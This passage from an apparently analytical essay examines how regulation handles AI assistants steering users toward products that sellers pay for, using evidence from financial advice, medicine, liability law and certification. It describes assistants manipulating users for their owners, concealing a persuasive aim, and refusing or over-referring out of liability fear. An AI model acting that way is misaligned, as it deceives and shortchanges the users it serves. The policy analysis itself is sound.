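People evidently will follow an assistant's biased advice even without months of good service from it. In the book experiment, a new chatbot changed about a third of people's choices, so long experience with an assistant may raise that share only moderately. Trust could still attract manipulation by making it more profitable, if people who have relied on an assistant for a year bring it bigger decisions or stop checking its answers elsewhere. The book experiment could not measure this checking because the researchers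 asked participants not to look the books up.

Long experience might also make users harder to fool, because they would know how the assistant normally writes and might notice a sudden enthusiasm for one insurer. Researchers could test both possibilities by giving two groups an assistant for several weeks. The assistant would be reliable on recipes and opening hours for one group but often wrong for the other. Both groups would then get the same biased advice about a fund, with real money at stake and the freedom to check the advice.

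## Third-party payments: disclosure, caps and bans

Many AI models favour a sponsor's product when a company instructs them to. A regulator could require the company to disclose the sponsor's payment, or could cap or ban the payment. Governments have tried all three on doctors and financial advisers. Economists disagree about whether customers gain, even in theory.

### How a commission moves a recommendation

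Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, modelled an adviser who recommends one of two products, A or B, to a customer who can't tell which suits her. The adviser isn't certain either, but has an estimate q of the probability that A is the better match. The sellers pay commissions of fA and fB on each sale. If the customer buys the wrong product, the adviser loses an amount w, for example through a fine or lost business. The adviser therefore recommends A whenever q is at least

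q* = 1/2 − (fA − fB)/(2w)

With equal commissions, q* is one half and the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to fit the customer. Suppose instead that the commission is 90 dollars on A and 80 on B, and that w, the adviser's cost from a wrong sale, is 50 dollars. Then q* is 0.4, so the adviser recommends A even to a customer with a 58 percent chance of being better off with B. Commissions of 1,090 and 1,080 dollars would have the same effect, because only the difference matters. If w were 10 dollars or less, the same difference would lead the adviser to recommend A to every customer.

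The loss w plays the same role here as d·v, the expected loss from being caught, did in the earlier example of an assistant's owner. When users can't detect bad advice, w is small, and a slightly higher commission can change many recommendations.

### Why disclosure or a cap can reduce efficiency

Commissions can be useful in this model when one product is cheaper to make. Suppose the right product is worth 200 dollars to the customer and the wrong one 100, and that A costs 20 dollars to make and B costs 60. The adviser's estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the customer can buy only what the adviser recommends, as with a prescription. Because A saves 40 dollars, the total gain is highest if some customers get A even though B would suit them slightly better, with the adviser recommending A whenever q is at least 0.3. The results below are for these invented numbers, with w at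 50.

| Rule | Commission from A | Commission from B | Lowest q at which the adviser recommends A | Average total gain per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden commissions | $90 | $80 | 0.40 | $138.00 |
| Disclosed commissions | $64 | $56 | 0.42 | $137.56 |
| Cap of $50 | $50 | $50 | 0.50 | $135.00 |
| Ban | $0 | $0 | 0.50 | $135.00 |

With disclosure, a customer who sees A's seller raise its commission trusts a recommendation of A less and will pay less for A. Both sellers therefore cut their commissions, but A's seller cuts more, so the adviser recommends A, the cheaper product, less often. A low cap removes the difference between the two commissions.

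The capped adviser gives the most suitable advice, matching 75 percent of customers with the right product, compared with 74 percent under hidden commissions. The efficiency loss, only about 2 percent in this example, comes from making more of the expensive product. Customers don't bear this loss, because sellers in this model always charge exactly what customers expect a product to be worth.

Disclosure helps when the adviser has little to lose. With w at 5 dollars, an adviser with hidden commissions recommends A whenever q is above 0.19. Disclosure raises that threshold to 0.33, close to the ideal. Ottaviani made the same point in Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* (2011), calling disclosure good policy where a broker's future reputation does not matter. The model's argument against disclosure is therefore weakest for the advice that users are least able to check.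 But disclosure helps in the model only if customers work out from the commissions how far to trust the advice.

The argument for commissions also assumes that the seller who can pay the most has the lowest costs. That assumption fails for the two index funds that earn the same before fees. The fund that charges 0.7 percent can afford a bigger commission because savers don't notice its fee.

### When steering raises every price

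Teh and Wright (2022), in *Intermediation and Steering*, found that steering raises both commissions and prices in a model where customers may refuse to buy if the price is too high. The intermediary ranks products by the commission multiplied by the chance of a sale, so a product that pays 20 dollars and sells half the time beats one that pays 12 dollars and sells three quarters of the time. A seller can profit by raising its price and paying the increase to the intermediary as commission if the extra recommendations bring in more sales than the higher price loses.

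More competitors make this worse, because each new seller joins the bidding for recommendations. As the number of sellers grows, the price approaches what a monopolist would charge, and nearly all of it goes to the intermediary. In an extension of Teh and Wright's model where some customers know all the products and prices, adding sellers lowers prices only if more than half of customers have this knowledge.

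In the basic model, all sellers end up paying the same commission, so the intermediary still recommends the best match. A researcher who compared an assistant's recommendations with the best available products would find no bias, even though users were paying too much for every product.

Teh and Wright are more favourable to regulation than Inderst and Ottaviani. In Teh and Wright's model, penalties for unsuitable advice lower prices. Disclosing commissions can also lower prices if some customers look further whenever the recommended product pays an unusually high commission, but it may have no effect.

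A complete ban may still go too far. Schuler (2020) points out in *Capping Commissions in the Presence of Price Competition* that an intermediary paid only for completed sales has a reason to avoid overpriced products, since customers may refuse them. In his model, a small commission therefore leads to lower prices than no commission. This wouldn't apply to an AI advisor's owner that earns money from clicks, whether or not the user buys.

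Property sales offer some evidence that commissions steer recommendations. *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage* (2018) covers 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011, and reports that homes offering the buyer's agent a lower commission were 5 percent less likely to sell and took 12 percent longer. This seems to have been because buyers' agents were reluctant to show these homes, not because sellers' agents were lazy.

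### How advisers respond to disclosure

In these models, disclosure changes what sellers pay and what customers believe. It may also change how advisers behave. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that advisers gave more biased advice when their clients knew about the conflict of interest.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment. Of the 147 student participants, some saw six jars of coins for about ten seconds each from three feet away. They guessed the value of the coins in each jar and earned more for accurate guesses. Others acted as advisers. They examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. They also gave a private estimate and earned money if it was accurate. The jars held $18.16 on average.

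| What paid the adviser more | Did the client know? | Average suggestion | Amount above the adviser's private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by 4 dollars, so clients had to discount the advice by that much more to be as well off as before. Cain and colleagues found that people generally discount too little. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Later experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that each of these effects can make advice more biased.

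However, Cain and Banker (2020) report in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that some experiments found that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They too concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

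An assistant could exaggerate more after disclosure even if nobody feels that disclosure makes it acceptable to mislead. If its owner trains it to increase sales, and a label makes users more sceptical, training will favour whatever style of persuasion overcomes their scepticism. Tests that give the assistant the same instructions with and without a label can't detect this.

### Labels and stated intentions

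*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of disclosure in an experiment with 1,500 British adults. Each participant rated a policy, talked to a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign, and rated it again. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the command to conceal its aim.

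Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, by 13.1 with the AI label and by 6.3 with the instructions. People learned almost nothing new from the AI label, since at least 98 percent of every group knew they were talking to an AI. Nearly 30 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr draw on research by Boerman and colleagues (2017) into sponsored posts on Facebook. Disclosure changes people's reactions when it reveals an intention they hadn't noticed, but has little effect when the intention is obvious. A label should therefore matter more on an influencer's holiday photo than on a hotel chain's own page.

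That may partly explain why "Sponsored" labels had so little effect in the book experiment. A label identifies the product someone paid to promote, but a user may still take the assistant's arguments for it as honest. However, participants had also read a warning that the assistant would promote some books, so they knew something about its intentions. The warning and labels together removed about a sixth of the persuasive effect, or perhaps a third at most, while the British disclosure removed half. Learning that the British chatbot had been ordered to conceal its aim may have discredited it more than learning the aim itself. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the whole set of instructions together, so they can't tell which part mattered.

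Disclosing an intention to influence people can also fail to protect them. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. The suggestions influenced students just as much when they had read that the source wanted them to answer too high or too low. Most people have opinions about public policy to fall back on when they distrust a campaign, but these students had little except the suggested number. Someone choosing a pension may be in the same position, because a notice that the assistant favours one fund gives her reason to be careful but doesn't help her decide which fund to buy.

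Disclosing the instructions also led participants to judge the campaign's methods less acceptable and to want stronger penalties for it, which could restrain owners. But disclosure's effect on persuasion could fade as people get used to such notices, and an owner could publish a misleading notice.

### The British and Dutch bans

Britain banned commissions on investment advice at the end of 2012, and the Netherlands introduced a similar ban in 2013. The British ban covered products such as pensions and unit trusts, but not mortgages. The Dutch ban included mortgages, and clients there now pay a fee whether or not they take out a loan, so the adviser no longer loses money by advising against borrowing.

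When Britain banned commissions, advisers changed what they recommended. The FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) reports that sales shifted abruptly around the time of the ban, from products that had paid high commissions to those that had paid little or none. Product charges fell by at least the amount of the old commissions. The shift in sales is good evidence that commissions had biased advice, though the consultants who did the research did not check whether individual clients got more suitable products. Advice probably became more expensive for some clients, and the consultants couldn't tell whether the total cost of investing had gone up or down.

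People with small savings are the main worry, because a fixed fee takes a larger share of their money. In 2014 the FCA found little evidence that advice had become much harder to get, and most advisers could take on more clients. But some clients decided that advice wasn't worth the price once they saw what it was, and some firms concentrated on wealthier people. The German think tank cep is more critical. Its *Ban on Commission in Financial Services Markets* says advice seems to have become harder to get after both bans, especially for the less well off.

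More recent British figures look better. Investment Executive, a Canadian trade publication, reports that 4.1 million adults had taken financial advice in 2020, a million more than in 2017, and that the share satisfied with it rose from 48 to 56 percent. Since these figures start more than four years after the ban, they don't show how many people it had already driven away. The industry seems to have adapted to the ban. According to the German consumer federation vzbv (2017), most of the firms and organisations in an official British consultation did not want commissions back.

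Mortgage advice became cheaper after the Netherlands banned commission. DutchNews' *Commission ban cuts financial advice fees* (2015) puts the average at 1,700 euros, down from about 3,000 in commission and fees before the ban. Advisers said their income had fallen by a fifth. Fees continued to fall once clients could compare them. Gowling's *Mortgage advice costing much less due to greater competition* reports a survey by the Dutch regulator that found a drop from 2,166 euros around the start of the ban to 1,749.

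Yet people may buy less advice when they can see its price, even if the price has fallen. Kramer (2018), in *The impact of the commission ban on financial advice seeking*, asked 1,174 Dutch heads of household to choose between a mortgage with advice and one without. In one version, the fee was 2,150 euros for the advised mortgage and 600 for the unadvised one. Another version showed interest rates of 2.60 and 2.51 percent instead of fees. On a typical loan of 200,000 euros, the difference in rates comes to about 180 euros a year, or roughly 1,800 over ten years.

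Across all the prices Kramer tested, 67 percent of participants chose advice on a new mortgage when its cost was part of the interest rate, but 55 percent did when they saw a fee. For refinancing, the share fell from 66 to 45 percent. People with more financial knowledge were the most likely to give up advice, which is reassuring, but many with little knowledge did so too.

The choices in Kramer's study were hypothetical, and the Dutch government tightened its mortgage limits in the same period, so the ban's effect on the real market is hard to isolate. Advice did survive the ban. *The Intermediary Market in the Netherlands 2025* (2025), by the advisers' trade body Adfiz, counts 5,602 firms serving 6.3 million households. Spickers and Jochem, at the University of Amsterdam, cite industry reports that fewer households seek advice, and are studying whether households ended up better or worse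 off.

### Separating advice from sale

A stricter approach is to stop the adviser from profiting from the sale. Currie, Lin and Meng tested this in 2014 with their student patients in Chinese hospitals. Some told the doctor they would buy any medicine elsewhere, so the doctor had nothing to gain from prescribing it. Doctors prescribed these patients fewer antibiotics, and the researchers concluded that money was the main cause of overprescription, at least for young and healthy patients. How doctors are paid also seems to affect how often they operate. Schuler cites a study by Shafrin (2010) in which specialists performed about 80 percent more operations when they earned a fee for each one.

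Separating advice from sales fails if the seller can still pay the adviser. Brinkley, the radio doctor, let independent druggists sell his remedies, but they paid him a dollar for each prescription.

A commission ban can also leave customers with advice from the sellers themselves. Dutch banks, for example, employ mortgage advisers who offer only their own bank's loans. *Commission Bans and the Source and Quality of Financial Advice* (Gorter, 2012) extends Inderst and Ottaviani's model to include such direct advice. In the extended model, the effect of a ban depends on how aware customers are of the incentives behind the advice, according to Central Banking's *Netherlands Bank paper trials ban on commission*. Customers who trust all advisers equally may switch from a broker paid by commission to a bank that is selling its own loans.

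### What the law requires of assistants

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. Notices of this kind made no difference in the British experiment. The Act also prohibits manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm, but the harm from steering a saver to a slightly more expensive fund may not count as significant.

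Other EU laws come closer to addressing the problem. Consumer law requires companies to disclose paid placement in search results, which should cover an assistant that ranks products for money. The EU's rules on political advertising go further by requiring advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they targeted the audience, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that these rules don't govern chatbots. EU financial law bans independent advisers from keeping commissions, though a general-purpose assistant doesn't normally operate as one.

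The United States relies mainly on its general ban on deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the ban and expects product endorsers to disclose payments that would surprise their audience. The payola law of 1960 applies to broadcasting, not to assistants. British consumer law also forbids hidden advertising, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover. None of these rules stops an assistant's owner from taking a commission that it discloses.

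### What a ban would cover, and who would pay

Referral fees, which an owner earns when a user buys what the assistant recommended, are the closest equivalent to an adviser's commission. A regulator could ban these fees or require every seller to pay the same amount, though equal fees would still give the owner a reason to have the assistant recommend buying something.

A ban on referral fees could exempt advertisements beside the answers, because the advertiser pays regardless of what the assistant recommends. The ban would also not cover an assistant that recommends its owner's products. Amazon, for example, profits without a commission when Alexa+ recommends something from its shop. To address this, a regulator would have to separate the assistant from the shop or require the assistant to treat the shop like any other seller.

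Sellers can also pay in less obvious ways. Inderst and Ottaviani mention financial firms that rewarded advisers with training courses at expensive resorts. A retailer could similarly reward an assistant's owner by buying its other services at a generous price. A ban on payments to owners also wouldn't stop outsiders from writing web pages for assistants to read, and sellers might move some of their advertising money into such pages.

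If a ban also covered advertisements, users would have to pay more or accept a worse free service. The loss would be small now, because ChatGPT's advertising brings in less than a dollar a year per weekly user, but OpenAI expects much more advertising revenue in future. Kramer's results suggest that many people would go without advice if they had to pay for it openly, even at a reasonable price.

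A ban only on payments for recommendations would cost much less. OpenAI already promises that advertisers can't influence ChatGPT's answers, and Perplexity promises that they can't buy a place among its product suggestions. If both companies are keeping their promises, a law making those promises binding would cost them no revenue.

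## Liability for bad advice

Banning a payment removes one reason to give bad advice, while liability makes the advisor pay when advice goes wrong, whatever the reason. Liability helped customers more than any other rule in the 2011 laboratory market. Software enforced it there by preventing experts from leaving a problem unsolved, whereas a court can act only after somebody has noticed a loss and complained.

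Liability deters undertreatment much better than overtreatment. An assistant that mistakes a heart attack for a strained muscle may get its owner sued, while one that recommends an unnecessary full-body scan probably won't.

### When customers refuse expensive repairs

Liability can even leave serious problems unsolved. *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability* (Li, Ouyang and Zhang, 2022) models a single liable mechanic whose customers can refuse a repair after hearing the price. The standard model's flat fee doesn't work here, because a big repair costs the mechanic more than customers would pay before they know what is wrong.

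Suppose a small fault costs a driver $100 if nobody fixes it, and a big one costs her $1,000. One fault in five is big. A small repair costs the mechanic nothing, and a big one costs him $400. He charges $100 for a small repair and $1,000 for a big one. If drivers always agreed to pay $1,000, he would call every fault big. They keep him honest by agreeing to the $1,000 repair only one time in ten, because calling a small fault big then earns him $100 on average, the same as telling the truth. He overcharges nobody, but nine out of ten big faults go unrepaired.

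Verifiability improves this, because a driver who can see which repair she got won't pay for a pump that the mechanic didn't replace. He would have to spend $400 to pass off a small fault as a big one. He can now charge $100 and $500 and earn $100 either way, so drivers have no reason to refuse. The model also allows worse outcomes, in which he overtreats some drivers and they turn down some big repairs. Even then, drivers accept more big repairs than under liability alone, and Li and colleagues show that this gain outweighs the waste from overtreatment.

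If only the mechanic knows what a big repair costs him, the ideal outcome is no longer possible. When few mechanics have low costs, prices are low enough for customers to accept every recommendation, and the mechanics with low costs sell a big repair to everyone with a small fault. When many have low costs, all mechanics are honest, but customers refuse some big repairs. Society is still better off than under liability alone.

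An assistant's user may also reject good advice out of suspicion, for example by ignoring a recommendation to see a specialist. A record of what the assistant checked might reassure them, and could also show whether it had made any effort. *Efficient Liability in Expert Markets* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2022) found that many levels of liability lead an expert to recommend the right treatment if the markups are close enough, but that the rule needs careful design if the expert is also to diagnose the problem properly. Unrestricted price competition can undermine the rule, which might happen if owners competed to offer the cheapest assistant.

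### Doctors who can be sued

Malpractice law makes doctors liable for negligent harm, and American states limit that liability in different ways. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, measured how liability affects treatment by comparing trends in states that had reformed their malpractice law with trends in states that hadn't. They studied almost all elderly patients on Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, who entered hospital with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 or 1990.

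Reforms that directly limited liability, such as caps on damages, reduced hospital spending by 5 to 9 percent, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* (Kessler 1999) estimates that the extra treatment doctors gave under legal pressure cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year. The reforms had more effect on patients with less severe heart disease, whose need for intensive treatment was probably less clear.

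States that reform their law may differ from others in ways that also affect spending. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from NBER, a US economic research organisation, describes a later study by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber that compared patients within one health system. American soldiers on active duty can't sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Their families can sue in both places. Frakes and Gruber used records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013 to compare soldiers' care on and off base, and used the families' care to allow for other differences between the two settings. They also followed soldiers who gained the right to sue because their base hospital closed.

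Both methods showed about 5 percent less hospital care for patients who couldn't sue. Diagnostic testing was 22 percent lower. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients did worse, but did not consider this conclusive. Soldiers are also healthier than most people, and military doctors are more likely to be salaried, so the effect might differ where doctors earn money from each test.

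Research since 2009 has given conflicting results on malpractice reform, according to *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates*. Estimates of the cost of defensive medicine have fallen but are still $55 billion a year in the United States. The two studies suggest that liability leads doctors to order more tests and treatment than patients need, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

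Kessler blames much of this on insurance. Malpractice insurance pays most of the damages if a doctor loses a case, which could make doctors careless. But health insurance pays for the extra tests, so neither doctor nor patient has much reason to refuse them. Similarly, the owner of an AI assistant has little reason to keep it from sending users to a doctor, since the user or an insurer pays for the visit.

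### Advisers who must put the client first

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put the client first. An adviser must handle the client's affairs with care and give up private benefits that conflict with the client's interests, and the client can claim compensation if the adviser breaches the duty. Because the duty applies to an adviser's motives as well as to bad results, it may cover steering that ordinary liability misses.

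In the United States, some financial advisers owe this duty everywhere, while broker-dealers owe it only in certain states. In the other states, broker-dealers must recommend "suitable" products but can choose the suitable product that pays them the most. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) compared sales in neighbouring counties on either side of a border between states with different rules. It used advisers who owe the duty everywhere to account for other differences between the states. The data covered every deferred annuity, a type of retirement investment, that one large company sold from 2013 to 2015.

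Broker-dealers with a fiduciary duty sold products that returned 0.25 percentage points a year more, after adjusting for risk, than those sold by broker-dealers without one. For the saver in the fund at 0.7 percent, that would add about 6,000 dollars over thirty years, nearly half of what she lost.

The duty also reduced the number of broker-dealer firms by 16 percent. Bhattacharya and colleagues used a model to estimate that the duty raises compliance costs but also makes bad advice less profitable, whereas opponents of fiduciary duty argue that it adds costs and closes firms without improving advice. When bad advice became less profitable, firms usually did better by improving their advice than by closing, so most of the closures came from the higher costs. The closures didn't noticeably change the mix of good and bad firms. The model predicts that a stricter duty would improve advice further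 and drive out more firms.

Clients didn't need to understand the rules to benefit from them. Many can't tell which kind of adviser they have and assume that every adviser is a fiduciary, but they can still complain and find out then what the adviser owed them. Even an unsuccessful complaint can be expensive for the adviser. If users could easily complain about an AI assistant, its owner might respond as advisers did.

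Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied variable annuities, whose value depends on investment funds the client chooses. Insurers usually pay brokers more for selling expensive annuities, and they found that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. In April 2015 the US Department of Labor proposed a fiduciary duty for advice on retirement accounts. Between the first quarters of 2015 and 2016, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52 percent and total variable annuity sales fell by 19 percent, from $32 billion to $26 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*.

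The rule had not yet taken effect, and a court struck it down in 2018, so firms seem to have changed what they sold because they expected liability. A comparison of two dates can't rule out other causes, but sales of expensive products fell much more, as we would expect from a rule against conflicts of interest. Some investors may have stopped buying annuities altogether, and these sales figures don't show whether they were better off.

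The two kinds of liability had different effects because they punish different things. A malpractice suit usually follows an injury, so a doctor reduces their legal risk by ordering an extra scan, while a financial adviser with a fiduciary duty increases theirs by taking an extra commission. Financial advisers' fiduciary duty is therefore the better model for an assistant that earns money from sellers.

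### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union's revised law on defective products applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from a defect even if they weren't careless. The law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It covers free products that a company supplies commercially, so it can apply to the free version of an assistant. The assistant's owner can't escape liability through its terms of use.

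Several of its provisions suit AI advice well. An owner remains liable for defects that arise from later updates. It also remains fully liable if an outsider contributed to the harm, for example if a fraudster exploited a security flaw in the assistant to plant dangerous medical advice.

But the directive doesn't treat information as a product, so it excludes the content of e-books and media files, for example. Courts will have to decide whether a harmful answer is a defect in the software or just bad information, like a mistake in a medical textbook. A user who took the wrong dose of a drug on the assistant's advice would want to argue that the assistant itself was unsafe.

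Claimants can recover for death, physical injury, medically certified psychological harm, damage to their property and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial losses. This excludes most financial steering. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates the gap with JPMorgan Chase's October warning that customers who give an AI agent their bank login will bear any losses themselves.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with financial claims. Proposed by the European Commission in 2022, it would have made it easier to prove fault in claims under national law, for any type of damage that national law compensates. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October,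 but Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the Socialist member Brando Benifei discuss how to divide responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. If a bank builds its assistant on another company's model, a customer may not know which of them caused the bad advice.

### American lawsuits and a duty of loyalty

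The best-known American cases concern deaths. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes a companion chatbot, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, a distinction close to the European one between software and information. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury decided the case. Parents of another teenager sued OpenAI in August 2025.

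Bills in the United States take a similar approach. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. A New York bill would make chatbot owners liable for advice that only licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, may give.

A duty of loyalty would apply the fiduciary principle to technology companies. The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed one for companies that hold people's data. It would forbid these companies to use the data or design their products against the interests of the people who trust them. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to an earlier proposal of this kind, arguing that a company whose profits depend on advertising can't be loyal to its users while meeting its duty to shareholders. A company that earns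 most of its money from subscriptions would have less trouble complying.

| Law or proposal | Losses it covers | Does it cover steering to a more expensive fund? |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | Injury, certified psychological harm, damage to property and private data | No |
| Withdrawn EU AI Liability Directive | Whatever national law compensates | Only where national law already did |
| American product liability | Mainly injury and property damage | Generally not |
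| American consumer protection law | Financial losses from deception, among others | Yes, if someone can prove deception |
| Duty of loyalty | Losses from disloyal advice, depending on the wording | Probably |

### One saver's claim

Suppose the saver with the fund at 0.7 percent discovers after five years that the assistant's owner took a commission for recommending the fund. She has little claim against the fund company, because it has delivered what it promised. She would have to sue the assistant's owner and prove four things.

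The first is that the owner owed her a better recommendation. The fund was adequate for a 35-year-old saving for retirement, so recommending it might satisfy the "suitable" standard for American broker-dealers. A duty of loyalty would forbid the recommendation, but a general-purpose assistant doesn't normally owe one, so she would probably have to argue that the owner deceived her by hiding the commission.

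She must also show that the commission influenced the advice, but her record of the chat contains only a sensible remark about the provider's long history. The evidence is in the owner's contracts, its instructions to the model and perhaps the model's training data.

The investor then has to show that she would otherwise have chosen the cheaper fund, which can be hard. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, 36 percent of investors chose the worse fund without advice, and 66 percent did when a chatbot with no stated owner promoted it. The chatbot therefore accounts for 30 of every 66 bad choices, or about 45 percent. A court that asks whether bad advice more likely than not caused the loss could reject all of these claims, even though the chatbot misled nearly half of the claimants.

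The answer changes if the court compares biased advice with honest advice. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 66 percent of investors chose it, compared with only 13 percent when the chatbot promoted the better one. The bias therefore accounts for 53 of every 66 bad choices, or about 80 percent, and a typical claimant should win. A duty of loyalty would make this the natural comparison, because it entitles the user to honest advice.

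Finally, she has to prove her loss, which is about 140 dollars after five years, about 720 after ten, and 13,000 by the time she retires. If she sues early, she can still switch to the cheaper fund and avoid most of the later loss, so a court would be unlikely to award her the full 13,000. No lawyer would take the case for a share of 140 dollars. If she waits until she retires, the loss is worth suing over, but the deadline for suing may have passed and the owner may have deleted the evidence.

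Even people with serious injuries often get nothing. Kessler cites research showing that only 1 in 15 patients injured by medical negligence received compensation. Five-sixths of the cases that led to a payment showed no evidence of negligence, and a claim took about four years on average. A saver who loses money through bad advice has even less chance of compensation, because the loss is much smaller and harder to see.

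### Logs, group claims and fines

If 100,000 savers received the same biased advice, they would together have lost about 14 million dollars after five years, enough to pay for lawyers and expert witnesses. A group claim could also compare how often the assistant recommended the fund before and after the commission began. The comparison would not identify which savers the commission had affected, but a court could award each saver in the group part of the loss.

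Group claims also face obstacles. European law lets consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people, but only if a law covers the loss. Many American consumer contracts require each customer to go to private arbitration alone, so a loss of 140 dollars is again too small to pursue.

Either kind of claim would need good records. For each recommendation, an owner could record the model version, its instructions, the web pages it read and any payment that depended on the answer. The EU directive gives owners a reason to cooperate in injury cases. The court presumes that a product was defective if its owner refuses an order to disclose evidence or if the product lacks a log that the law requires. If a case is too technical for the claimant to prove fully, showing that a defect was likely can be enough. Machine learning is one source of such complexity, which the directive gives as an example.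 A legislature could extend these rules to financial losses.

An owner could also exploit what these logs contain about people's health and money. A law could limit this by letting the owner store the logs only for investigations and requiring it to delete them after a fixed period.

Regulators can act without identifying each victim, because they need to prove that the owner steered savers, not what each saver would otherwise have done. To deter steering, the fine must account for the chance that the owner isn't caught. Suppose an owner makes a million dollars by earning 10 dollars from each of 100,000 savers. If it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 10 million dollars to make steering unprofitable on average. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can fine a large company far more than that.

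Regulators don't always use such powers, though. If they waited for savers to complain, as the FCC waited for complaints about payola, most steering would go unpunished. Fines also leave savers uncompensated unless the regulator can order the owner to repay them.

### What excessive caution would cost

An assistant's owner can reduce their legal risk by making the assistant less useful. For example, they could have it refuse questions about drugs, or tell everyone with a stomach ache to see a doctor.

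Users with no good alternative lose most when liability rules lead an assistant to withhold advice. If its only answer to people who can't easily afford a doctor is to see one, some will pay for a visit they didn't need and others will do without any advice. A rule that prevents some bad answers could still make these users worse off.

Financial liability could have a similar effect if owners stopped answering questions about pensions. The drop in the number of broker-dealer firms suggests some would, especially small companies that can't spread legal costs over many users. The remaining firms' clients got better products, but the annuity records cover only buyers, so they leave out people who gave up looking for advice.

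An owner has less reason for this sort of caution under a duty of loyalty than under liability for every bad result. An honest assistant that recommends a fund for good reasons hasn't broken the duty if the fund then does badly. In medicine, a court could ask whether the assistant's advice was reasonable given what the user had told it, and could count needless referrals against it as well as missed illnesses. Identifying needless referrals would require evidence from many conversations, because a single one looks just like a prudent referral.

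## Certification and independent audit

A certifier, unlike a court, can look for steering before anybody complains. It can also examine thousands of an assistant's answers, which no single user could do. If a million users share the cost of a million-dollar audit, each pays a dollar.

But users can't judge an audit any better than they can judge the advice, so certification is also a credence good. A seal can also raise the reward for steering. If the seal increased the share of users who follow the advice from a fifth to three fifths, the owner in the earlier illustration could earn $4 million more by steering undetected, so it could pay up to that much for a seal it didn't deserve.

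### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

In the late 1990s an organisation called TRUSTe began certifying websites' privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. An earlier version, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009), used data from SiteAdvisor, a company Edelman advised. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to websites with single-use email addresses to see how much junk mail followed, and installed their downloads on test machines to look for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4 percent of the 924 with the seal failed these tests, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms,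 which have more ways to fail.

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

TRUSTe charged the websites it certified up to $7,999 a year and relied largely on their own descriptions of their practices. It revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and required no changes in response. One certified company, Direct Revenue, made advertising software that was known to install itself without consent and to reinstall itself after users removed it.

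TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before being certified. Even if its checks were that strict, they covered less than visitors assumed. A site could send people hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal, because TRUSTe's rules didn't limit junk mail.

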